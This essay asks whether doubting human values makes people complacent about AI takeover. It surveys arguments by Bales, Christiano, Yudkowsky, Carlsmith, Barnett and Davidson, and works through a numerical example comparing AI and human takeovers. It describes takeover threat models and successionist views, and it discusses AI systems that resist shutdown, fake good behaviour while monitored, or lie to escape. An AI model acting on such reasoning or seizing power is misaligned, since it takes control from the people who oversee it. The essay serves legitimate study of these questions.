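# Does doubting human values make people complacent about AI takeover?

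## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain decisive power over the world without legitimate human authorization. This has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it ever will. Most people who take the possibility seriously want to prevent it, partly because they assume that the future will go better with humans in charge. Some people doubt that assumption. They point out that humans wage wars and treat one another badly, and ask why an AI would do worse. Others worry that people who no longer think human control is worth much may stop working to keep it.

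An AI takeover is only one way that people could lose control of events. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word "takeover" only for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. If a group of generals used AI to subdue everyone else, that would be a human seizure of power. People might also gradually hand decisions to machines, out of trust or under pressure from competitors, until nobody could follow what the machines were doing. That could be disastrous, but it wouldn't be a takeover. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call it passive loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

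### Why an AI might seize power

The AI in takeover scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers or humanity intended, in ways that matter. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that the word is also used more loosely. Some engineers call a chatbot misaligned when it makes things up. Social critics call a recommender system misaligned when it encourages addiction, even if it does just what its designers asked. Researchers who fear takeover mean a system that is very good at bringing about outcomes nobody wanted.

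Bales lays out the standard argument for why such a system would seek power, though he has doubts about it. AI progress is fast and may speed itself up, so future systems could outperform people in many fields, outnumber them, and be embedded in armies and markets. Some of these systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, either by design or as a by-product of training. Power helps with nearly any goal. For example, a system that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to win at chess can both use more money. Both also fail if someone switches them off, which gives each a reason to resist. Seeking power would be harmless if developers could reliably give AI systems goals that include respect for people, but nobody has yet solved that technical problem. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)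 lists the belief that it does as a common misconception, since training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system strategizes consciously.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds the argument weak because of how much misalignment it requires. Some misalignment in AI agents would be unsurprising, but it could be as harmless as a scheduling assistant caring a little too much about punctuality. A takeover requires the much stronger prediction that an agent will either care far too little about people losing power, or care about something else so intensely that this other goal outweighs its concern for them.

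Opinions vary widely. *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably but still thinks the possibility deserves study. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of worrying properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It covers only systems released up to mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

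### Why survival might not be enough

Much of the public discussion is about extinction, but many researchers would count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if people survived it. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, they take away people's capacity to build a decent life, including the capacity to find food and shelter and form friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could suffer one of these without another. A population that was well fed, entertained and free to fall in love, but had no say over where civilisation goes, would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

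Two considerations make this look catastrophic and not merely sad. The first is that it would be permanent. A country can throw out a bad government, but people who have lost all influence cannot correct a mistake, including trusting the wrong machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used notion of existential risk reflects this, since it covers extinction and also anything that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for desirable future development. The second is that removing people from decisions would remove a protection against extinction, because, as Bales notes, many decisions today lie with people who care whether humanity continues.

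Still, Bales avoids claiming that every loss of human control would be bad. A cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a public losing democratic control of one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that control over oneself is usually good, while control over others, as in slavery, is not. These points are modest, but they make doubts about human values relevant. If human control is good only so far as humans use it decently, then a person with a low opinion of humans has a reason to value it less.

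### From doubt to doing less

Spelled out, the worry has four steps.

1. A person comes to doubt that human values are good.
2. She accepts the parity claim: that a future directed by AI would be, in expectation, about as good as one directed by humans, or better.
3. She infers that a takeover would matter less than she had thought.
4. She does less to prevent one, or helps to bring it about.

"In expectation" means averaged across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. So the parity claim could be true even if the AI future turns out badly. For example, an even chance of an excellent future or a worthless one can be worth as much in expectation as a guaranteed future that is moderately good.

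Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the people who build AI, voiced a version of the worry in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She recalled a man at a conference telling her that everyone there was fretting about what would happen to humans, whereas his own fear was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By monkeys he meant humans, whom he thought less deserving than superintelligent AIs. Sun does not think the view is common inside the AI companies, but she has heard it from influential people. She thinks it makes safety and policy work very hard to move forward, because the people involved no longer agree that humans should stay in control.

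Qureshi wondered whether this was just posturing and edgy humour. Sun agreed that some of it was, but said such jokes let people say what they otherwise couldn't, and that they shape careers. Her evidence about careers concerns a different joke, about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no stake in AI, which she has seen push young workers toward jobs at AI companies. She gives no example of someone leaving safety work because they had come to think poorly of humans.

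Other critics have related concerns. Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, has tried to explain in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why such ideas spread near AI development. Humanist critics object to how proponents of these ideas talk about people. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argued in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that the rhetoric of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Émile Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that granting AI models moral standing would provide an ethical pretext for putting human needs second. These critics are not all describing the same four steps, and Vallor's objection would apply even if no AI ever seized control of anything.

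The steps also differ in kind, so different evidence is relevant to each, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

Doubting human values and accepting parity are both moral judgments, but the doubt concerns only humans, while parity compares them with AI. Someone can think people are dreadful and still expect a misaligned AI to be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* comes about as close to parity as anything written by people who worry about AI. It argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Yet its authors call AI takeover a serious risk. Part of the reason may be the paper's own caveat that an AI takeover would be strong evidence that the attempt to give that AI good values had failed. A person could therefore trust the average AI more than the average human and still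 dread an AI that seizes power. The paper also compares AI with a single human who seizes the world, which is a much lower bar than humanity governed, however imperfectly, by elections and courts.

The step from parity to "takeover matters less" is a practical inference, and a person can accept parity without drawing it. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a kind of territoriality: people may protect themselves and their descendants even if somebody has "proved" that another arrangement would be better. One commenter found this self-defeating, because if people may ignore a proof that they ought to give way, the founders of AI companies may ignore a proof that they ought to stop building. This objection has some force against a general licence to ignore arguments, but less against the narrower claim that a person need not consent to her own replacement, since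 that claim doesn't permit anyone to impose risks on others. Parity also concerns only how good the future would be overall, not whether the people alive now would survive the transition.

The last assumption is a psychological prediction that people who think takeover matters less will act on that belief. Moral philosophy can't settle whether they will. People sometimes keep working on things they no longer believe in, out of habit, loyalty or the need for a salary, and sometimes stop working on things they still believe in. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer humanity's permanent disempowerment, but saw no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it from arriving. He had concluded that people couldn't change the outcome, not that humans were worthless.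 Sun found the same fatalism among AI researchers, often expressed as "if I don't do it, they're going to do it", and thought it was more common than wanting AI to rule. Resignation therefore has to be ruled out before a researcher's neglect of safety can be attributed to a low opinion of humanity.

### When doing less is complacency

Complacency means putting less effort into preventing takeover than one's own beliefs and values justify. Suppose Leila spends ten hours a week campaigning for AI safety because she thinks an hour of it does twice as much good as an hour spent raising money to fight malaria. Then she accepts an argument for parity and concludes that an hour on safety does only half as much good as an hour on malaria, so she moves her ten hours to malaria. She is not complacent, because her effort still matches her own beliefs and values. She may well be mistaken about what is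 valuable, and the way to correct that is with a better argument.

Now suppose the argument shook her only a little. If a friend asked, she would say that an hour of safety work still does one and a half times as much good. Yet her safety work drops from ten hours to two, and she spends the other eight watching television. This is complacency, because her mild doubt justified a small adjustment at most.

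A survey showing that doubters work less on safety would not by itself show that doubt makes people complacent. Researchers would also need to know what the doubters believe and how much effort those beliefs warrant, and few people keep a ledger like Leila's.

### Four places to end up

People who talk about this worry tend to run together four attitudes that call for different responses.

Oskar is indifferent to AI takeover. He thinks the world would be about as good either way, so he would make no effort to cause or stop one. One of Sun's contacts sounded like this when he told her he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what happened to humans next year.

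Beatriz is a successionist, meaning she thinks it would be acceptable or desirable for AI to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium full of people with such views. One of them, a researcher at a major AI company, said he was "okay with it" if humans did not survive, since AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Unlike Oskar, Beatriz cares a good deal about what comes next. The symposium's theme was a "worthy successor", and an AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips would not be one, so she might fight that takeover harder than Oskar would. Torres objects to the label "successionism" in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) because it hides a larger group who reject replacement by AI but would still like transformed, machine-merged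 versions of themselves to replace our species.

Wen supports a handover, a deliberate transfer of final authority from humans to an AI judged trustworthy, with humans surviving. This position is called handoverism, and it became publicly disputed in November 2026. Wen can oppose takeover as fiercely as anyone, because the handover she wants would be authorized and would happen only after people had satisfied themselves about the AI's values. Her difficulty is explaining what would make it legitimate. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. If one company handed over the world on its own authority, everyone outside the company would have trouble telling Wen's plan from a takeover.

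Tom is an accelerationist, which means he thinks AI development should go as fast as possible. Some who share that view care little whether humans stay in charge. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement called effective accelerationism, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't favor minds that run on cells over minds that run on chips. But Tom wants cures for his parents and cheap energy for his children. He is closer to the investor Marc Andreessen as *My Cover Story in Jacobin* portrays him. Tom expects a golden age of abundance and fears mainly that regulators will stifle it. He has never doubted human values, yet he may be doing more than Oskar to make a takeover likely.

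## Why do some people think humans are no better than AI?

Doubts about human values usually start from undisputed facts about how people behave. Most people eat meat, and many of them admit in private that they dislike causing animals to suffer. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, uses this as his main example of people putting self-interest ahead of conscience. The philosophers Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point to sociopaths and sadists when they question whether AI should follow human preferences at all. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, cites Stalin. But showing that humans behave badly is not enough to show that they are no better than AI, because AI systems might behave worse. Barnett, Carlsmith and the safety researcher Paul Christiano have each explored reasons to think they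 would not, and have reached very different conclusions.

### An AI worth handing the universe to

Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, published the essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" in 2018. He set aside what would happen to people on Earth and asked whether humans would have any reason to be pleased if AI systems with their own goals spread across all the other stars and galaxies and got what they wanted.

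Christiano sees two reasons it could be good for AI systems to achieve their goals. The systems might be aligned, wanting what people want. Or they might flourish on their own terms, and people might be happy for them despite wanting different things. He spends most of his time on the first possibility but considers the second a plausible plan B.

He sets a high bar for plan B. An AI is a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 90.

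Whether an AI would pass is a separate question from whether it can suffer. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* (2023), a commentary on the essay, points out that an AI might be a moral patient, meaning that its welfare counts, without having preferences that anyone else should want satisfied. For example, a dictator's ability to feel pain is a reason not to torture him, but not a reason to put him in charge of a country. Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions. Developers will be able to optimize AI systems to seem sympathetic, and people who then object to handing over the universe will look like moral monsters.

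Christiano also thinks that optimists choose a flattering comparison when they picture AI systems as humanity's children, who will go out among the stars and make some strange new kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to picture them as corporations, with an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of some strange new kind of profit. He says neither comparison is accurate, but his point is that nobody has justified the optimistic one.

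One reason he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors is the golden rule. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth cheating the people of Alpha Centauri, and an unaligned AI might be in much the same position relative to humans as an alien civilisation is. Humans have all the power over it only because they got here first. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as humanity did, but he admits that real AI almost certainly doesn't.

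Christiano invents a case where the symmetry is nearly exact. Engineers simulate an Earth-like planet and wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less mature than our own. Then they show its people the real world and hand them control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and receive another inside somebody else's simulation, and none would have to run a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their own planet and collect a second one. So the engineers first test the simulated people and release only those who would make the same offer to others who passed the same test. Christiano adds that we can't be sure we aren't the ones taking the test, which gives even a self-interested civilisation some reason to be generous.

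Christiano calls this plan "completely insane", and nobody could carry it out, but he uses it to show that an AI could be a good successor without being aligned. Anyone who would trust the simulated people has accepted this, and then has to work out which unaligned AIs would be good successors. One commenter objected that the simulated people seem trustworthy only because they are so much like us, in which case they are aligned after all. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses narrowly for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. But the commenter has a point, because the example supports trusting minds with a history like ours, and no company is building AI by simulating evolution.

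Christiano's own estimates put the value of unaligned AI well below that of aligned AI. Forced to guess, he said that the value of an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about 25% of what humanity loses by failing to build an aligned one, and that more thought might move this to zero or above 90%. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. The loss looks smaller in the second estimate partly because that estimate also averages over the chance that alignment succeeds.

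Even so, he called the question of which AIs are good successors his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. Hardly anyone had worked on it, people would need the answer before handing over control, and it might be easier than alignment. He still kept working on alignment, and would prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. People with an aligned AI can take as long as they like to think about what is worth wanting, and can still hand over control afterward. If they hand it over first, they can't take it back. He points out that both sides of this debate can want a universe that is eventually full of valuable AI. They disagree about whether to settle for whatever kind people can build today.

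### If small errors ruin everything

Christiano thinks at least some unaligned AIs would do well with the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a future cut off from human morality would almost certainly be worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that human values have several parts, and that losing just one of them could make the future worthless. He imagined that a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about feelings but not what they referred to might spend eternity feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

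Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and only some humans have it. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with one pointless goal, has no such wish. If the people who want a wonderful future lose all influence over it, nothing else would bring one about.

An idea called extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for why a small error in an AI's goals would do so much damage. Suppose a teacher judges essays by their length. Among the essays that students actually write, longer ones are often better, so her rule works tolerably well. But if a machine searches every possible string of letters for the longest one that fits on a disk, it will return gibberish, because length goes with quality only across the small range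 of texts that students produce. Similarly, an AI with almost the right goals might behave well in ordinary life. But once it can rearrange galaxies, the arrangement that scores highest by its goals may be no better by ours than a random one, which would have very little value.

Carlsmith is troubled that nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines. If any small difference in values leads to disaster under extreme optimization, then small differences between people should too.

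People's values differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a simulation, two futures that Yudkowsky counts as worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups read the same blogs and agree about most everyday decisions, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of pleasure to mass-produce. Many people also care mostly about themselves and their families, so they want good things for different people.

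Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that these disagreements would fade if people thought for long enough. He also notes that safety researchers reject the same hypothesis for AI. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, expects the first artificial minds to have many half-consistent drives, and their final goals to depend on accidents in how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct mistaken beliefs, but mistaken values aren't corrected in the same way. Carlsmith asks which part of this isn't also true of people. Humans do start out closer to one another than to any AI, but nobody has shown that they start out close enough for their values to converge.

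The same distrust can extend to humans. If a slight difference in values is fatal, I shouldn't trust anyone's values except my own. Mine might change if I read a book or fall in love, so I shouldn't trust my future self either. The only safe ruler of the universe would be me as I am now. Carlsmith calls this position a deeper atheism. Yudkowsky has no faith that the universe or a clever machine will turn out to be good, but he keeps some faith in other people, which the deeper atheist also gives up.

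Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips, and that several of the argument's assumptions are open to question. He is also wary of judging a person by whether someone else would like the universe she would create as an all-powerful optimizer. Almost nobody meets that standard, and society has never needed anyone to meet it. People with different values live together partly because laws, rivals and limited resources stop any of them from imposing everything they want. This suggests that much of the danger from AI comes from one agent having unchecked power. Carlsmith isn't wholly reassured by this, because AI might destroy the existing balance of power, and a balance among many AIs with worthless goals wouldn't help humans who had no power of their own.

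A reader of his essay raised a related objection. If every newcomer with different values made existing people worse off, population growth would be bad for them, yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. Newcomers bring trade and inventions as well as competing wishes. This is a decent reason to doubt that different values are dangerous in themselves, but a weaker reason to relax about AI because, as the reader conceded, AI systems might band together against humans.

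*On the fragility of values* offers a technical reply to the fragility argument. It claims that human values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but fairly robust once they have been fully specified. Suppose an AI maximizes U, which includes everything humans value, plus some foreign goal W. If W can add at most one unit to the total, the AI will never sacrifice more than one unit of U to get it. If one unit is a small amount, the world will still be good. So a mind that adds a modest foreign goal to the full set of human values may do little harm, while a mind that lacks one of those values may do a great deal. If most people have roughly the full set and differ in what they add to it, the fragility argument against AI need not apply to them. It would still apply to a pure egoist, whose goals leave out everybody else.

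Carlsmith's argument implies that anyone who thinks even a tiny error in an AI's values would ruin the future needs to explain why the differences between humans' values wouldn't. They could show that humans' values are similar enough, or accept that small differences in values matter less than they thought, in which case a slightly misaligned AI may also be less of a disaster.

### What people would do with obedient machines

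In a 2023 post, Barnett predicts that if engineers solve alignment, in the sense that AI systems do what people want, people will mostly spend the gains on themselves. His argument doesn't assume extreme optimization. Solving alignment would roughly amount to making people much richer, and there is plenty of evidence about how people spend money. In 2019 the median American household put 3.1% of its spending into gifts and charity, and most of the rest went on things like housing and cars. Barnett grants that this isn't a full measure of anyone's altruism, but people today are many times richer than their ancestors and have not become selfless.

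Rich people spending money on themselves isn't terrible if everyone is rich, but Barnett worries about those who can't spend, such as farm animals now and perhaps AI systems later. If AIs worked harder or were cheaper to train when they could suffer, their owners would have a reason to let them suffer, and he considers this at least somewhat likely. An obedient AI wouldn't object, since nobody would pay for one that put strangers' interests ahead of its owner's. He concludes that the moral value of alignment is uncertain and could be negative, though he allows in the same post that unaligned AIs might want even worse things.

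One commenter thought that people would eventually satisfy their selfish desires. A person can use only so many houses, so once everyone is unimaginably rich, most resources might go to moral projects, which have no such limit. Barnett replied that it isn't obvious that people today give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did. Neither has much evidence, because no past growth has brought people anywhere near the wealth the commenter had in mind.

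In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argues that total utilitarianism gives people little reason to favour aligned AI over unaligned AI. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, no matter whose it is. Many people who work on AI risk are drawn to something like this view, and it is often why they care so much about the far future.

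He points out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, whereas an AI that replaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, whose members might well be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may arise fairly easily in complex minds. A silly goal needn't make a life empty, since an AI might get as much satisfaction from a paperclip as a man can get from a luxury watch.

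Barnett also doesn't expect a misaligned AI's goals to be that silly. Developers train AI largely on human writing, so he thinks even a misaligned system will probably pick up human ideas about what matters, though he accepts that it could understand those ideas without caring about them. Humans are also poor utilitarians. Few want to create happy beings for the sake of it, and most would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals there, so an unaligned AI could be more utilitarian than humanity. Barnett sees considerations on both sides and judges that alignment work is plausibly about neutral in value for a total utilitarian.

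This is the parity claim, or close to it, and it drew sharp replies from two safety researchers in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt objected that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. Greenblatt expects nearly all value to come from someone deliberately trying to create good lives, and very little from the by-products of consumption. If so, the selfish majority of humans or AIs hardly matters, and the comparison is between morally serious humans and any AIs that resemble them. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on views like his much more than AIs would, because current training may leave AIs with odd and specific values. Barnett answered that bliss counts the same whether someone creates it for herself or for others. Greenblatt replied that some ten billion people enjoying themselves would add up to very little compared with what the same resources could support.

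Rohin Shah put his objection as a toy model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values that all use humanity's moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of the thousand equal weight, so utilitarianism gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number of value sets, S, drawn at random from the million. Utilitarianism has an S/1,000,000 chance of being among them and gets a weight of 1/S if it is, so its expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever the value of S. The utilitarian does a thousand times better with the aligned AI, simply because she already knows that her values are among those humans hold.

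The model assumes that AIs will share our concepts, but sharing them isn't enough. Its weakness is that it draws the AI's values at random. If training on human text passes on some of what people care about, and not only the vocabulary, the thousandfold advantage shrinks, though nobody in the exchange had evidence about by how much. Barnett instead argued that we don't know the values of the next human generation either, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago, so Shah should worry about grandchildren almost as much as about machines. Shah agreed that he would be unhappy if future people came to glorify war and slavery, but he expects to have more in common with future people than with an unaligned AI.

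Another commenter raised Christiano's point that aligning AI first keeps options open, because humanity can still decide later to let other minds spread. Barnett thought this arbitrarily privileged human values. He argued that today's people will die and be replaced in any case, so the choice is only about who replaces them. The two men are closer on the facts than this suggests, but they differ over what humans would do with the extra time. Keeping the option open is worthwhile only if humans will use it reasonably well. Christiano has some confidence that people who stop and think will come to want better things, while Barnett expects them to pursue material consumption.

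He still supports alignment work. Utilitarianism is only one of the moral views he considers, and he also gives weight to the people alive now, for whom aligned AI is clearly better. But he generally opposes pausing AI, since a delay would deprive living people of the wealth and longer lives he expects AI to bring. At least one reader went further, commenting that doubts about whether misaligned AI is clearly bad had helped move him from AI safety towards animal welfare.

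### Three strengths of doubt

A person who says human values are no good might mean any of three things, and the writers here differ in which one they mean.

She might mean that human values are flawed. Christiano, Carlsmith, Barnett, Dale and Saad all accept this. Christiano even sees the flaws as a reason for humans to keep control, because they need time to improve their values before they do anything permanent.

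Someone who says humans are no better than AI might mean that human values are no better than an AI's. Barnett tentatively defends this view in his 2024 post, but only by the standards of total utilitarianism. The deeper atheist in Carlsmith's essay reaches it because he expects almost nothing of value from either AI or other people. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. Forethought makes a related comparison between AI and a randomly chosen human.

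Or she might mean that human values are worse than an AI's, so the future would go better without people in charge. None of these writers asserts this. Barnett comes closest, suggesting that alignment might do net harm and that unaligned AIs might care more about the general good than humans do.

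## Does the argument compare flawed humans with an idealized AI?

Whether human values are better than an AI's depends on which humans and which AI are being compared. People on both sides of this debate often switch from one pair to another without noticing.

The argument involves at least three kinds of humans. Barnett's spending figures describe people as they are, Christiano hopes for better values from people after long reflection, and other writers imagine one man who has seized the world. The kinds of AI vary at least as much. They include today's familiar chatbots, which are mostly polite and helpful, and an imagined ideal AI, like the simulated people whom Christiano would trust with the universe. They also include the AI most likely to seize power, which no one has yet observed.

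Whether humans or AIs look better depends on which humans and which AIs are compared. A patient chatbot looks better than Stalin, but humanity after a thousand years of careful thought looks better than an AI that lied to escape from a laboratory. Suppose someone reasons that people are cruel, that the chatbot on her phone is kind, and that an AI takeover therefore wouldn't be so bad. She has compared actual humans with today's chatbots, but her conclusion is about the AI most likely to seize power.

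### Comparing two takeovers

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025) is more careful than most. Davidson wants to compare a human who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. But he first compares a random person with a typical future AI, and explains why he expects the AI to behave better.

Davidson explains this by how humans and AIs are rewarded. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Each person also learns that selfishness is sometimes rewarded, because society tries to punish bad behaviour but can't read thoughts or watch everyone all the time. An AI absorbs human selfishness too, since developers first train it on huge amounts of human writing. But they then fine-tune it by rewarding answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. They can monitor what it does far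 more closely than any society monitors its citizens, and they can reward it for kindness far more often than anyone rewards a child. So he thinks it is no accident that the chatbots of early 2025 seemed humble and cooperative.

Davidson sees two ways this could go wrong. First, once AI systems outperform the people supervising them, developers may accidentally reward them for only appearing to do good work. He hopes that bootstrapping, which means using each generation of trusted AI to check the next, will help. Second, developers are running out of internet text, so they will increasingly train AI on tasks like programming, where a computer scores the result automatically. This could instil drives to make progress minute by minute and to skip anything that isn't strictly necessary, or even an aversion to seeing from the clock that a task is running late. An AI with those drives might do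 its job very well and still waste most of the universe. Davidson expects it would create a lot that humans value anyway, because some of the kindness would survive. He suggests training programming AIs in a virtual company, where they would have colleagues and customers to treat well.

Davidson then considers what kind of person or AI would seize power. Most people never try to take over the world, so anyone who does is probably worse than average. He expects a self-obsessed person with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). An AI that seizes power is also likely to be worse than the average AI, possibly by a wider margin. This is because people mostly want familiar things such as friendship, games and pleasure, while nobody knows what future AIs will want. AI values might be better than human values on average but vary more, in which case the worst AIs would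 be much worse than the worst people.

Davidson thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it wants the distant future to contain. Developers try to give AI good values and to make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. They might fail at corrigibility but partly succeed with the values, so a takeover would be strong evidence that the AI wasn't corrigible but only moderate evidence that it wanted something terrible. Davidson also doubts that an AI would want anything very alien, because he thinks humans and machines naturally arrive at similar concepts. He considers humans more likely to be sadistic or vengeful. He also argues that an AI able to conquer the world would be too clever to make some of the catastrophic blunders a human might make, although he admits that a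 human dictator could take an AI's advice.

Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but both would be disasters. A person who cites this view in support of the parity claim is treating a human dictator as representative of humanity as a whole.

### How a takeover selects for bad values

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters that somebody has seized power. In it, 1,000 AIs and 1,000 people each have one opportunity to take over the world.

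| Group | Number in the group | Chance that each seizes power | Expected takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs with good values | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| AIs with alien values | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Ordinary people | 950 | 1% | 9.5 |
| Ruthless people | 50 | 20% | 10 |

In this example, 20% of the AIs have alien values, but those AIs carry out 40 of the 48 AI takeovers, or 83%. Ruthless people make up 5% of the humans and carry out 10 of the 19.5 human takeovers, or about 51%. Because of this selection, both the AIs and the people who take over are worse on average than the groups they come from, and alien AIs account for a larger share of AI takeovers than ruthless people do of human takeovers.

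Whether that makes AI takeover worse also depends on how good each future would be. Suppose a future run by a good AI is worth 100, one run by an ordinary person 60, one run by a ruthless person 10, and one run by an alien AI 0. A randomly chosen AI would then produce a future worth 80 on average, and a randomly chosen person one worth 57.5. But selection reverses the order, because the AIs that actually seize power would produce futures worth only about 17 on average, compared with about 34 for the people who do.

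The result is easy to reverse. If good AIs seized power 10% of the time instead of 1%, because their developers had given them good values but failed to make them corrigible, only a third of AI takeovers would be by alien AIs, and the average would rise to about 67. Davidson has this possibility in mind. The result also reverses if the original takeover rates stay the same but ruthless people are sadists whose futures are worse than nothing, at −50. The average for human takeovers then drops to about 4, below the 17 for AIs. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how closely bad values go with a willingness to seize power and on how bad the worst people would be, and nobody has good estimates of either.

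The example could mislead in other ways. It sorts minds into two kinds, when real values vary by degrees. It also gives everyone the same opportunity, though heads of governments or AI companies, or perhaps someone who stole a powerful model, would be best placed to take over the world with AI. It treats the 1,000 AIs as independent, but copies of one model share the same training. It may be better to read the 80% as the chance that a developer's methods work than to assume there would be four good AIs to restrain each bad one. Finally, the table's figures of 48 for AI takeover and 19.5 for human takeover depend on the percentages chosen, so they don't show that AI takeover is more likely.

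### What Davidson's readers disputed

Davidson also posted the essay on LessWrong, where a commenter called evhub replied that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Evhub thought alignment would probably have been easy enough for Davidson's view to hold if developers had kept to training on text followed by a little fine-tuning. But evhub expected much more reinforcement learning that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. Davidson asked whether this made takeover worse or only more likely. Evhub answered that it did both, because the difficulty of alignment affects whether an AI has values that lead it to seize power and how bad those values are.

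Another reader argued that a sufficiently clever AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards and keeps its options open. An AI that cared about people and one that cared about paperclips would earn the same rewards, so training could not select between them. This is a serious problem for Davidson's argument about rewards, because the extra monitoring would only confirm that the AI behaves well while monitored. The problem is less serious if a model acquires its values before it is clever enough to fake them, and keeps them afterwards. Nobody in the thread had evidence about whether this would happen.

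Several people thought Davidson was mistaking a performance by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for its character. One compared Claude to an alien who has landed on Earth and realized that humans will kill it unless it is nice. Another asked what it would mean for Claude to differ from a role it plays in every relevant situation. A third answered that ruling the world would be so unlike anything in training that past good behaviour might be a poor guide. That seems right. Even if it is unclear what it means for Claude to be "really" nice, there is an answer to whether it would stay nice after a takeover, though nobody can safely find it out.

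A commenter also disputed Davidson's claim that AI won't want alien things, pointing out that neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, a system meant to recognize tumours learned to recognize rulers. Someone else replied that this shows an AI may not want what people tell it to want, but "find rulers" is still a goal that people can understand. The first commenter conceded the point and said it was only an intuition that more complex systems would have stranger goals. But a goal that people can understand can still be disastrous. Life would be terrible under an AI that cared only about winning at chess.

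One reader argued that hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, because most of what people want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Another replied that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with an obedient machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader thought even this would be far better than extinction, since the survivors might one day build something better.

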